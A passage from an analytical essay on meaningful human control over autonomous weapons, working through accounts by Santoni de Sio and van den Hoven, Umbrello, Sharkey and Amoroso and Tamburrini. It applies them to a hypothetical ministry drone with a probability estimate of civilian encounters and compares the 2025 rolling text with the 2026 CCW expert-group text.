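Using current practice as the standard also makes its shortcomings hard to notice. Horowitz and Scharre themselves mention in a footnote that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War of 2003. They give this as a real example of an error for which possibly no human would be held responsible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published their paper, told the treaty talks that the paper's findings helped explain control over weapons that are not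 autonomous, but it left open whether the concept of meaningful human control was useful or necessary (CNAS, 2015).

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza from the philosophy of free will. It holds that people are responsible for an act if the way they came to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise a strong reason to go out, but be unable to. This person's way of deciding does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's way of deciding may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people decide and act. They turn the theory's requirements into two necessary conditions of meaningful human control, which they call tracking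 and tracing.

Tracking requires the whole system of people, procedures and machines to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts. They define it with the help of Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a drone to find out whether children are at a target. The drone tracks this fact if two statements are true:

1. If children were there, the drone would report children.
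2. If no children were there, the drone would not report any.

The drone has to report correctly both in the situation it is in and in situations that could have occurred but did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies almost perfectly. The software was reacting to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. In the same way, a drone that recognised tanks by the churned mud around them could do well in every trial on wet ground and fail on a dry road. The system also has to hold fire when the facts give the responsible people a reason to do so. No sensor is perfect, so someone must also decide how reliable the system needs to be.

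Tracing requires at least one person who helped to design or use the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects, but they need not be able to act at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame for drinking before driving. Likewise, a pilot who cannot overrule an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split second may be at fault for not having checked it before the flight. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

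The requirement that one person meet both parts matters in practice. Programmers might know that their recognition software fails at dusk but assume that the commander will decide when to use it. The commander might fully accept responsibility but believe that the software works at dusk. Even though no one lied or broke a rule, the weapon would be outside meaningful human control because no one person both understands it and feels answerable for it.

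With these conditions, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between two others. Asaro wants a human decision shortly before each attack. They think this is not always necessary, because a person can control an outcome from far away and long in advance. Roorda, a writer on military targeting, argues that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks are sufficient. They object that a procedure does not give a commander the ability to follow it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon:

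- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be present;
- its ability to comply with the law in that particular place;
- how much supervision the mission needs;
- whether the staff could deactivate it at once;
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
- how well its operators have been trained.

A general whose day is already full may sign a form that covers all six points without being able to judge any of them.

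The tracking condition does not specify whose moral reasons count. They could be the operator's, the minister's or the legislature's, and people who disagree about this will also disagree about whether a weapon is under control. A weapon can also be under meaningful human control when its use is unlawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is so if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants. It is then easy to know whom to prosecute, but a ministry cannot conclude that a weapon is acceptable just because people control it.

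### Umbrello's two tiers

Ekelhof holds that the military organisation as a whole has control. The mission against the compound went through six steps, known in the military as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and the pilot contributed little to any of them. Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacked meaningful control and that the debate pays too much attention to the last operator. On this account, analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders each have some control. This fits how air forces work. However, an organisation can go through all the right steps while each member assumes that someone else has done the checking, and planning does not determine how a weapon behaves within the limits set for it.

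Umbrello therefore treats military planning and design as two levels of control. At the operational level, planners set the objectives, the legal limits and the area in which the weapon may strike. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that meets the conditions of tracking and tracing. If the design is poor, planners send out an opaque weapon whose behaviour they cannot judge. Engineers also depend on planners to tell them whose intentions the weapon should follow, so Umbrello wants planners on the design team.

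Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy, where a weapon selects and attacks a target without human involvement, is unproblematic if strict conditions are met at both levels. Plans restrict such a weapon just as they restrict a soldier. More autonomy could even increase control if it made the weapon follow its commanders' intentions more closely. If the weapon kills a civilian and the planners had accepted this risk in a lawful estimate, responsibility traces back to them. If it kills far more civilians than they had accepted, investigators would examine whether its designers made it responsive enough. If it was not responsive enough, Umbrello considers the deployment unlawful. He does not recommend building such weapons.

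The argument uses "full autonomy" in two senses. One is freedom from any plan, and Umbrello is right that no weapon or soldier has that. The other is choosing a target with nobody involved. Critics mostly object to this, and a weapon could do it even under the tightest plan. Tracing a death back to a briefing or a design, as Umbrello does, establishes who should answer for it afterwards, but not that anyone could have prevented it.

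### When the situation changes after launch

Suppose the ministry had built the drone and its planners had worked carefully. At dawn they check fresh images and find the search area free of civilians, because the police have closed the road. They limit the mission to forty minutes, confirm that enemy armour is moving through the area, and launch the drone. Ten minutes later, shelling hits a nearby town. Families on tractors get around the roadblock and cross the fields, and an armoured vehicle stops among them. The drone correctly identifies the vehicle and attacks.

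By the standard that Umbrello adopts for the design level, the drone was not under meaningful human control during this attack, because it failed the tracking condition. The families were a strong reason to hold fire, and neither the drone nor anyone watching it responded to them. The tracing condition was met if the commander understood the drone and accepted responsibility. Nobody made a mistake at the operational level, since the drone stayed inside its area and struck the right type of target, but the estimate of civilian harm was no longer accurate.

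He grants that planning may be insufficient when a weapon meets changing situations, and puts his hope in better design. But he regards this mainly as a problem for weapons on the ground and thinks that replacing an aircraft's pilot looks benign. The compound probably makes flying look safer than it is, because planners had examined that one building and it could not move. The ministry's planners would have approved a kind of vehicle without knowing where any such vehicle would stop. The important difference is therefore between fixed and moving targets, since a weapon can hunt moving targets from the air as well as on the ground.

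Some designs would have changed the outcome. A drone that could detect people near a vehicle might have held fire, though it could not have judged whether the vehicle was important enough to justify the risk. An officer with a working radio link and a wide view of the field could have stopped the drone. A shorter mission would have left less time for conditions to change. An artillery shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, whereas the planners' information about the field could become forty minutes old. Umbrello's conclusion therefore holds only under certain conditions. An unsupervised weapon can remain under control if its planners can foresee every reason to stop that could arise during the mission, which is possible at an isolated radar station, for example, but not near a road.

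### Properties that engineers could build in

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for an engineer to implement. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives four properties from them. Its examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but each property has an obvious counterpart in a weapon.

One property is an explicit moral domain of operation. Car makers already specify the roads and weather an automated car is designed for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the situations in which a system ought or ought not to operate. People can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but they ought not to use it that way. In the ministry's case, the specification forbids the drone from searching a village street, even though it may be technically able to.

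Another property is that people and machines have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. If "clear" on the screen means that the drone has found no armoured vehicles, but the officer reads it as "no civilians", the two representations are incompatible.

The remaining properties concern responsibility. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. It would therefore be wrong to blame an officer for a strike if they had only three seconds to react or needed a superior's permission to intervene. There should also be explicit links between what the machine does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A record showing who approved the target profile and which strike resulted from it would be one such link.

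The rule about ability and authority adds most to the other accounts, because someone could understand a weapon and accept the blame for it, as tracing requires, without having any power over it. The four properties are proposals that came out of discussions among engineers, designers and philosophers. The argument for them includes no trial showing that systems with these properties stay under better control than systems without them.

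### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would replace the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. In Australian military doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and means directing how others carry out orders. Many Western forces follow a philosophy called mission command, which began in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. Hepworth and colleagues think this relationship suits advanced machines better than constant direction.

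In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders could take responsibility in advance through an "advance control directive", which would set out what an autonomous system may do in situations they have considered beforehand. The idea is modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. It is meant for cases where people cannot supervise a system as it operates. They cannot follow a large swarm in real time, or a weapon that reacts faster than they do, or stay alert for weeks while an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at a few knots. Commanders would prepare with exercises, trials and simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, so that a person can examine each of them at a human pace.

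The directive is a good way to make planners think before a mission, but the medical comparison has limits. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas commanders would be deciding about strangers who have not consented. Relatives and doctors can interpret a patient's directive in situations it did not foresee, but nobody can do so for a drone without a radio link when families drive into the search area. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this use of directives, and does not specify which legal or operational limits a directive should contain.

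Mission command also depends on soldiers' ability to understand a commander's purpose, notice that an order no longer serves it, and refuse an unlawful order. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several principles they answer both yes and no. The law offers another reason for caution. Roff and Moyes point out that commanders are responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they have effective control over those subordinates. Command in the legal sense therefore presupposes control, so even if the ministry adopted a new word, it would still have to explain how its officers would exercise control.

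### Whether the term is too vague

There are so many accounts of meaningful human control that it is reasonable to doubt whether the term can guide anyone. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition it could become an "empty platitude" that seems to resolve the problem and leads to bad policy. Two governments could both promise meaningful human control when one means that an officer confirms each strike and the other means that a general signed a plan the day before. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) uses the tracking and tracing framework but still finds an ambiguity in the debate to resolve before developing the framework further. Meanwhile, states have moved to other wording, including "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

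In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini regard "meaningful human control" as the right approach to the problem, but not as its solution. Diplomats had struggled to draw a line between automated and autonomous weapons, and a definition would not settle what anyone may do. The term shifts the question to what kinds and levels of control people ought to exert over any weapon. Negotiators can bargain over the answer, and Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a graded one.

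Roff and Moyes add that existing law is also vague, since a state can interpret a word like "attack" so broadly that hardly any human judgement remains. A separate requirement of control would make such a broad interpretation harder. These replies justify using the term "meaningful human control" in negotiations, but someone still has to specify the norm, and an official who writes only that term into a contract has not done so.

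### Conditions for the ministry's drone

The staff specify the norm as six conditions that an outsider could check. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes a shorter test of time, geography and discernment. Time and geography appear in the second row of the table.

| Condition | Accounts that support it |
|---|---|
| Whoever orders the launch can state the purpose, the drone's known errors and who is likely to be in the area | Article 36; Roff and Moyes; Horowitz and Scharre; in part Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
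| Written limits fix the type of target, the area and the period, and the drone stays within them | Roff and Moyes; Ekelhof; Umbrello; Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues; Devitt; Cook for area and period |
| If a new reason to hold fire appears, the drone or its supervisor detects it and the attack stops | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; Umbrello; International Committee for Robot Arms Control |
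| A person can call off a strike after launch | International Committee for Robot Arms Control; in a weaker form Roff and Moyes |
| Each new attack needs a new human order | Article 36; Asaro; Roff and Moyes |
| A named person understands the drone, knows that they will answer for it and has the power to stop it or refuse the launch | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven for understanding and answering; Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues for power |

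The fourth and fifth conditions are the most disputed. Horowitz and Scharre would not require that every attack can be called off, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not insist on a human decision just before each attack. The staff include both conditions because this drone would choose its targets after launch, near a road.

They then apply the list to the two versions the minister allowed them to study. In one, an officer confirms every attack. This meets the fifth condition, but it could still put the officer in the position of the person with the light bulb. If the screen shows only a close-up of a vehicle and the label "armoured", the officer cannot see a bus beside it or a crew climbing out to surrender. The drone's software would not detect these things either, so the third condition fails. The staff therefore require that the screen also show the target's surroundings and that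 the officer have enough time to look. Automation bias could still lead an officer to accept the label without looking.

In the other version, the drone attacks unless an officer stops it. This version fails the fifth condition if one launch order covers every vehicle the drone finds. The staff change the proposal so that the drone waits after each strike until the officer orders it to continue. The officer also needs a warning before each strike, with enough time to understand what is on the screen and stop the attack.

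Both versions depend on the radio link, because only the officer can supply many of the reasons for holding fire. The staff write that the drone must stop searching and attack nothing if the link fails. An enemy could then protect its armour by jamming the link. The army objects that the rule gives up one of the main military advantages of autonomy, but the minister accepts the loss. The statement still has blanks for the size of the search area, the length of the mission and the number of seconds an officer needs.

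## Setting the degree of control for each context of use

The ministry's staff left blanks for the size of the search area and the length of the mission because no single figure suits every use of the drone. A supervising officer will rarely have a reason to stop an attack during ten minutes over empty desert, but could have many during six hours beside a road. For this reason, proposals between a ban and unrestricted development often make the control a weapon needs depend on what it attacks, where, for how long, and whether a person can still intervene.

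Amoroso and Tamburrini, a professor of international law and a philosopher of science, argue that the single rules proposed for all weapons tend to be too loose or too strict. They consider the Dutch government's "wider loop" too loose. Under it, commanders exercise enough control by planning the attack, but planning gives them little control over targets that a weapon finds only after launch. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict because it would prohibit ships' autonomous guns and rocket defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, to which few people had objected.

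### Sharkey's five levels

A rule that requires different degrees of human control in different contexts needs a scale of control. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018) adapts one from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
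| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person has the time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

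The verdict on level 3 is surprising, because a person approves every attack. Sharkey bases it on psychology. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts slow reasoning. When they reason quickly, they suppress doubt and ignore whatever is out of view. An operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may feel certain that they are loading rifles. Another may see a man firing a gun and not look for the wolf attacking his goats. A computer's suggestion makes such mistakes more likely. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong.

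At level 4 the operator also has little time, and the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Sharkey objects that this undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

The experiment is a good reason to distrust approval buttons, but it tested only one interface and cannot show that every form of approval fails. Levels 2 and 3 can also be hard to tell apart. If the ministry's drone finds only one vehicle, choosing it from a list of one is much the same as approving it. Sharkey warns that operators may accept the top entry of a ranked list. Whether the person deliberates therefore matters more than the level. Applying his rejection of level 4 to every weapon would also forbid a ship's crew to let its gun fire at incoming missiles while they watch.

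### Three jobs for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini use Sharkey's scale but reword level 4. Their version has a person supervise the weapon with the power to override it, and omits the limit on time. They call their changes slight, but the shortage of time was one of Sharkey's main reasons for rejecting this level, and a crew facing a missile still has little time.

To find the right level of control for a weapon, they ask what a human must contribute. They identify three jobs and consider control meaningful only if people can do all of them.

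The first role of human control is to act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. For instance, testers have gotten image-recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches. A weapon could therefore outperform soldiers on average and still make an error that any soldier would have caught.

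People must also remain accountable under criminal law. A conviction usually requires proof of intent or knowledge, which is difficult if the commander could not foresee the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if giving the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and withholding the order would prevent it. To know this, the commander needs good grounds for believing that the real battlefield resembles the one in the plan. Compensation from the state would not replace criminal responsibility, because it pays for the damage without punishing the crime.

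The remaining job is moral agency. A person, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect the lives, bodies and property of people in the war, including enemy soldiers. This requirement comes from the argument about dignity, which the minister has rejected. He can still accept most of the resulting rules because the other two jobs also support them.

### Rules that link a context to a level

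Amoroso and Tamburrini connect contexts to levels with "bridge rules" of the form "if the context is this, then the level must be at least that". The context has three parts:

- what the weapon does: whether it attacks or defends, whether planners chose the target beforehand, and whether there are people in it;
- where it operates, and above all whether civilians or friendly forces are there;
- how it works, for example whether it circles in search of targets, learns, or coordinates with others in a swarm.

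One of their rules requires level 4 control when a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a place orderly enough to be predictable. At level 4, a person must supervise the weapon's choice of targets and be able to override it.

Without an agreed rule, the default is level 1 or 2. States could permit a lower level of human control only by international agreement, for a specified kind of weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest the following exceptions:

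1. Level 4 may be acceptable for weapons with purely defensive functions against objects.
2. Level 3 may be acceptable when planners have chosen the target in advance. The operator then only has to confirm that nothing has changed that would make the attack unlawful.
3. Level 3 may also be acceptable against people or crewed vehicles in a "fully structured" setting, such as the high seas or a desert, with no civilians present. The operator can then check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.

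Circling, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they favour level 1 or 2. Level 5 is compatible with meaningful control only if the area and period are small enough that the choice of target reliably traces back to a person. An officer who fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks has still chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile also has a mode in which it searches a box on the map, and Amoroso and Tamburrini think that in this mode the missile chooses the targets. They report that an earlier version with only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

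By default, the scheme amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons, which is stricter than the talk of flexible levels suggests. At levels 1 to 3, a person chooses or approves every target, so a weapon at these levels is not autonomous under the functional definition. The only real exception is for defence against objects.

The argument for the scheme is based on legal and moral duties and does not include trials of operators. The lack of trials matters most for the third exception, which relies on a person at level 3 to notice that a crew is surrendering. Cummings's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the person would notice.

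### Three weapons compared

A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea fits the exception for level 4. The missiles have nobody inside, civilians are usually far away, and the gun defends a place where its crew can watch it. The same gun would not fit if its crew set it to fire at aircraft, because the exception covers objects and a pilot is a person. Sharkey cites the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in Iraq as an example of what a hurried veto can lead to. Moving the ship into a crowded harbour would also change the context, even with the same gun.

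The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli loitering munition, can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. A military radar is a lawful target and few civilian objects resemble one, but civilians may be near it. An enemy can drive a mobile radar from an empty field to a school, and its signal stays the same. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require a person to choose each radar. If planners had already located one fixed radar and sent a munition to destroy it, an operator's confirmation could be enough.

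A weapon aimed at people in a city has neither advantage. A fighter may surrender or be wounded within seconds, and the ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle can look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. Many civilians are nearby, and planners cannot list the situations that will arise. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 control. The ICRC would prohibit any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people directly, in a city or elsewhere.

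### How the limits work

A level of control determines who acts last before a strike. Operational limits reduce the number of situations in which that person, or the weapon, could make a mistake. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (ICRC and Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2020) groups control measures into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on the environment and human supervision. Limits also matter legally because, in the ICRC's view, a user can judge every possible strike in advance only if strict constraints keep the number of outcomes small.

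Limiting the type of target makes it more likely that an object matching the target profile is still a lawful target when the weapon strikes, because a tank, unlike a requisitioned lorry, does not change status. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, a limit that had just dropped out of the draft treaty text. This limit does not protect people near those objects.

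A smaller area contains fewer people and is easier to check before launch and watch afterwards. Armed forces can also put up barriers to keep civilians out. For a mobile weapon, the limit on the area has to cover its flight path and the reach of its warhead, since a drone at the edge of the area can hit something outside it.

Limiting the duration of a search limits how old the planners' information can become. Its age is counted from when someone last looked at the area, which may be well before the drone arrives. If a five-minute search is based on a picture taken half an hour before it starts, the information is thirty-five minutes old by the end.

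A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a mistake. If the software mistakes one kind of trailer for an armoured vehicle, it will probably do so every time, and a drone with six munitions could destroy six trailers before anyone understood why. The cap has to apply to the whole operation, because twenty drones with one munition each can make the same mistake twenty times.

The ability to abort an attack is meant to catch problems that the other limits failed to prevent. For this to work, a person has to notice the problem and decide in time, the order has to reach the weapon, and the weapon has to respond before impact. Jamming can stop the order from getting through, so the ministry's drone must stop by itself when it loses the link. The ICRC also asks for effective supervision and, where necessary, for weapons that destroy or disable themselves.

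### How often the drone would meet civilians

The army suggests loosening control near the road when a fresh image shows no civilians. The staff could then treat the area as empty, and an officer would only have to approve the vehicles the drone selected. The staff test this proposal with a simple calculation.

The staff assume that civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, at an average of 6 an hour, or 0.1 a minute. The chance that none enters during a search is then *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718, *r* is the average number of arrivals per minute and *t* is the length of the search in minutes. The chance that none enters in any given minute is about 90%. For a ten-minute search, the staff raise this chance to the tenth power.

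| Length of search | Average number of civilian vehicles | Chance of meeting none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 10 minutes | 1 | about 37% |
| 40 minutes | 4 | about 2% |
| 6 hours | 36 | practically none |

Area and duration have the same effect in this formula. If the staff added a second road with equal traffic to the search area, the chance for a ten-minute search would fall to about 14%, the same as for a twenty-minute search with one road. These figures concern only encounters with civilian vehicles. The chance of attacking one also depends on how often the software makes recognition errors.

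The calculation assumes that the area is empty at the start, the average stays the same, and each vehicle arrives independently of the others. Real traffic breaks all of these assumptions. The calculation also leaves out people on foot.

If nobody checks the area just before the search, some vehicles may already be there. When a vehicle takes three minutes to cross, even a one-minute search has only about a 67% chance of encountering no vehicles, because any that entered in the previous three minutes are still there.

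Vehicles also travel together. If the same six vehicles an hour came as one convoy, arriving at random once an hour on average, a ten-minute search would have about an 85% chance of meeting none. That looks much safer than the 37% chance when vehicles arrive independently, but a drone that did meet the convoy would meet six civilian vehicles at once. The chance of meeting none can therefore improve while the worst result gets worse, even though the average remains one vehicle per search.

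The most dangerous assumption is that average traffic stays the same. Fighting brings armoured vehicles into an area and drives civilians out of their homes, often at the same time. If shelling raised the traffic to 60 vehicles an hour, a one-minute search would have no better a chance than a ten-minute search on a quiet day. A count from a quiet week would therefore mislead the staff when the army wanted to use the drone.

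The staff conclude that they cannot treat the area beside the road as empty, even for ten minutes. They compare it with a closed military plain further away, where guards have seen about one civilian vehicle a week, and set different limits for the two places.

| | Beside the road | Closed plain |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles on a quiet day | about 6 an hour | about 1 a week |
| Largest search area | 2 km by 2 km | 5 km by 5 km |
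| Longest search | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chance of meeting none, on the simple assumptions | about 37% | about 99.8% |
| Officer's part | chooses each target (level 2) | approves each target that the drone selects (level 3) |
| Strikes for each order | 1 | 1 |

A search beside the road would meet one civilian vehicle on average, so the officer has to expect one every time. A search on the plain has only about a 1 in 500 chance of meeting any. Over a hundred searches, though, the chance of meeting at least one rises to about 18%, so the staff still require an officer's approval.

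They drop the version in which the drone attacks unless an officer stops it. The drone would hunt crewed vehicles, so it does not fit Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defence against objects. Miller would have allowed this version against a mass attack in a place without civilians, and the army may request that exception in writing if it can describe a realistic case.

### How the scheme could fail

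A level of control that suits the context at launch may be wrong ten minutes later, as when the families on tractors crossed the fields after the planners had found them empty. Sorting contexts in advance cannot prevent this. The best response is to set the level for the worst context planners can reasonably foresee during the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels 3 and 4 also keep a person connected to the weapon until it strikes, though this helps only if the person can see the change. For the plain, the staff add a rule that the search ends as soon as anyone sees a civilian there. These measures don't address changes that nobody foresees or notices, but shorter missions make such changes less likely.

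Critics also fear that exceptions will grow. A state might first accept autonomous fire against missiles, then against drones, then against the vehicles that launch them. There is some evidence of this. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told reporters that armed forces already use autonomous weapons in "broader environments", according to Al-Monitor (2026). It also reports that experts know of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

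Amoroso and Tamburrini propose keeping weapons at level 1 or 2 by default, so a government that wants more autonomy has to persuade other states to allow it expressly. They contrast this with the proposal of the ICRC (2021), which prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon and permits the rest under strict constraints. Amoroso and Tamburrini have also narrowed their own exceptions. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), they were open to level 4 for weapons that defend any site or vehicle with people in it, but two years later they accepted it only for defence against objects. The default protects people only where it is binding, and no treaty contains it, so for now each government writes its own list of exceptions and can extend it.

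The people who want to use a weapon may also describe the context to suit themselves. A commander could call a drone that flies ahead of a convoy "defensive", or call a valley "fully structured" without checking whether there are shepherds in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require states to notify each other of every exception they propose and give reasons for it. They point out that the 2012 US directive set different levels of control for different uses but let senior officials override them, so a weapon that fails a review one year could pass the next.

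Notification works between governments but does little to restrain a brigade commander under pressure. Measurable criteria help, because another officer can check a traffic count more easily than the label "structured". But a commander can choose a quiet morning for the count. The staff therefore assign the classification to an office outside the brigade, which must count traffic at different times of day and on days with fighting nearby. The classification expires after 24 hours. A commander may demand more control than the classification requires, but not less.

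## Checking the design against what states have agreed and dispute

The ministry set its own limits on area, time and targets, and a later minister could drop them. Its legal adviser therefore compares the draft specification with rules written by others. She first sorts these rules by how binding they are. Some are law, and an officer who breaks them can end up in court. Some are non-binding texts that states have agreed on. The rest are policies that governments have written for their own forces, or demands from humanitarian organisations and campaigners.

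News coverage can blur these differences. The agreed text is non-binding, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but the title of The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) might lead a reader to think that new law exists.

In the example, the ministry's country has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but that the convention has no protocol on them. The ministry must therefore already follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and review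 any new weapon. No binding rule specifically covers a ten-minute search, a confirming officer or a drone that aborts when its radio link fails.

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

States have negotiated new rules mainly through a two-tier approach. Switzerland's delegate described it in September as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under this approach, a ministry would first check whether its weapon belongs to a prohibited class. No safeguard can make a prohibited weapon acceptable, but the ministry may use other weapons under certain conditions.

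The effect of this approach on existing law depends on which weapons it prohibits. A cautious version bans only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. This mostly restates existing law, though it could settle some arguments about how the law applies. A more ambitious version also bans weapons that existing law does not clearly forbid.

The 2026 version of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposal is ambitious. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit. States would restrict all other autonomous weapons. In August, the ICRC proposed wording that would outlaw any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people.

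The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon of this kind would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and a weapon that cannot recognise surrender might in effect do this. The ICRC also sees a risk that police forces will use such weapons if states develop them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks these weapons would probably be incompatible with that standard. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify them.

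The ministry's drone would pass the ICRC's test because its target profile describes vehicles. It would still kill the men inside, so the ICRC's proposal does not satisfy someone who, like Heyns, objects to any machine taking a life without a human decision. The proposal's practical advantage is that an inspector can read a target profile before anyone uses the weapon. Armies will object that it would allow autonomous weapons against an enemy who fights from tanks but not against one who fights on foot or from pick-up trucks.

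Tanks also fall within the ICRC's limit to targets that are military by nature. "Armoured vehicles" is broader, because it includes ambulances built on armoured hulls, which the law protects. The staff add armoured ambulances to the things an officer must look for on the screen.

### The text that states adopted in September

A group of government experts under the convention (the GGE on LAWS) met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss "elements of an instrument". Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The provisional version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the reminder that nothing is agreed until everything is. The group adopted its final report by consensus during the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document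 CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The table compares the two texts. For the adopted one, it follows the accounts of the chair and of Human Rights Watch.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in these tasks | Also based on capability, with an exception for targets that people have determined themselves |
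| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Law that human control must serve | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | No reference to design and development |
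| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | No clause in these terms, but the draft of July 2026 had one | No reference |
| Making, acquiring and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | No such paragraph |

On 3 September, the chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on other changes to provisions that had wide support.

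### A definition by capability

According to a United Nations transcript, shortly before the adoption the chair put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that its intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on either one but had not adopted them.

An officer will choose or approve each of the drone's targets, so under a definition based on use, the drone would count as a remotely controlled weapon. On the chair's reading, it is an autonomous weapon if its software could also attack without an order, even if nobody ever switches that function on. If the ministry left the function out, the drone would not count as an autonomous weapon under either definition. The staff decide to check it as one anyway, because a later update could add the function.

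The exception covers a weapon that people send against a target, or a "specific group of targets", that they have determined themselves. Fire-and-forget missiles were the main case in the debate. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified. The exception does not cover a weapon that picks its targets from a category such as "armoured vehicles".

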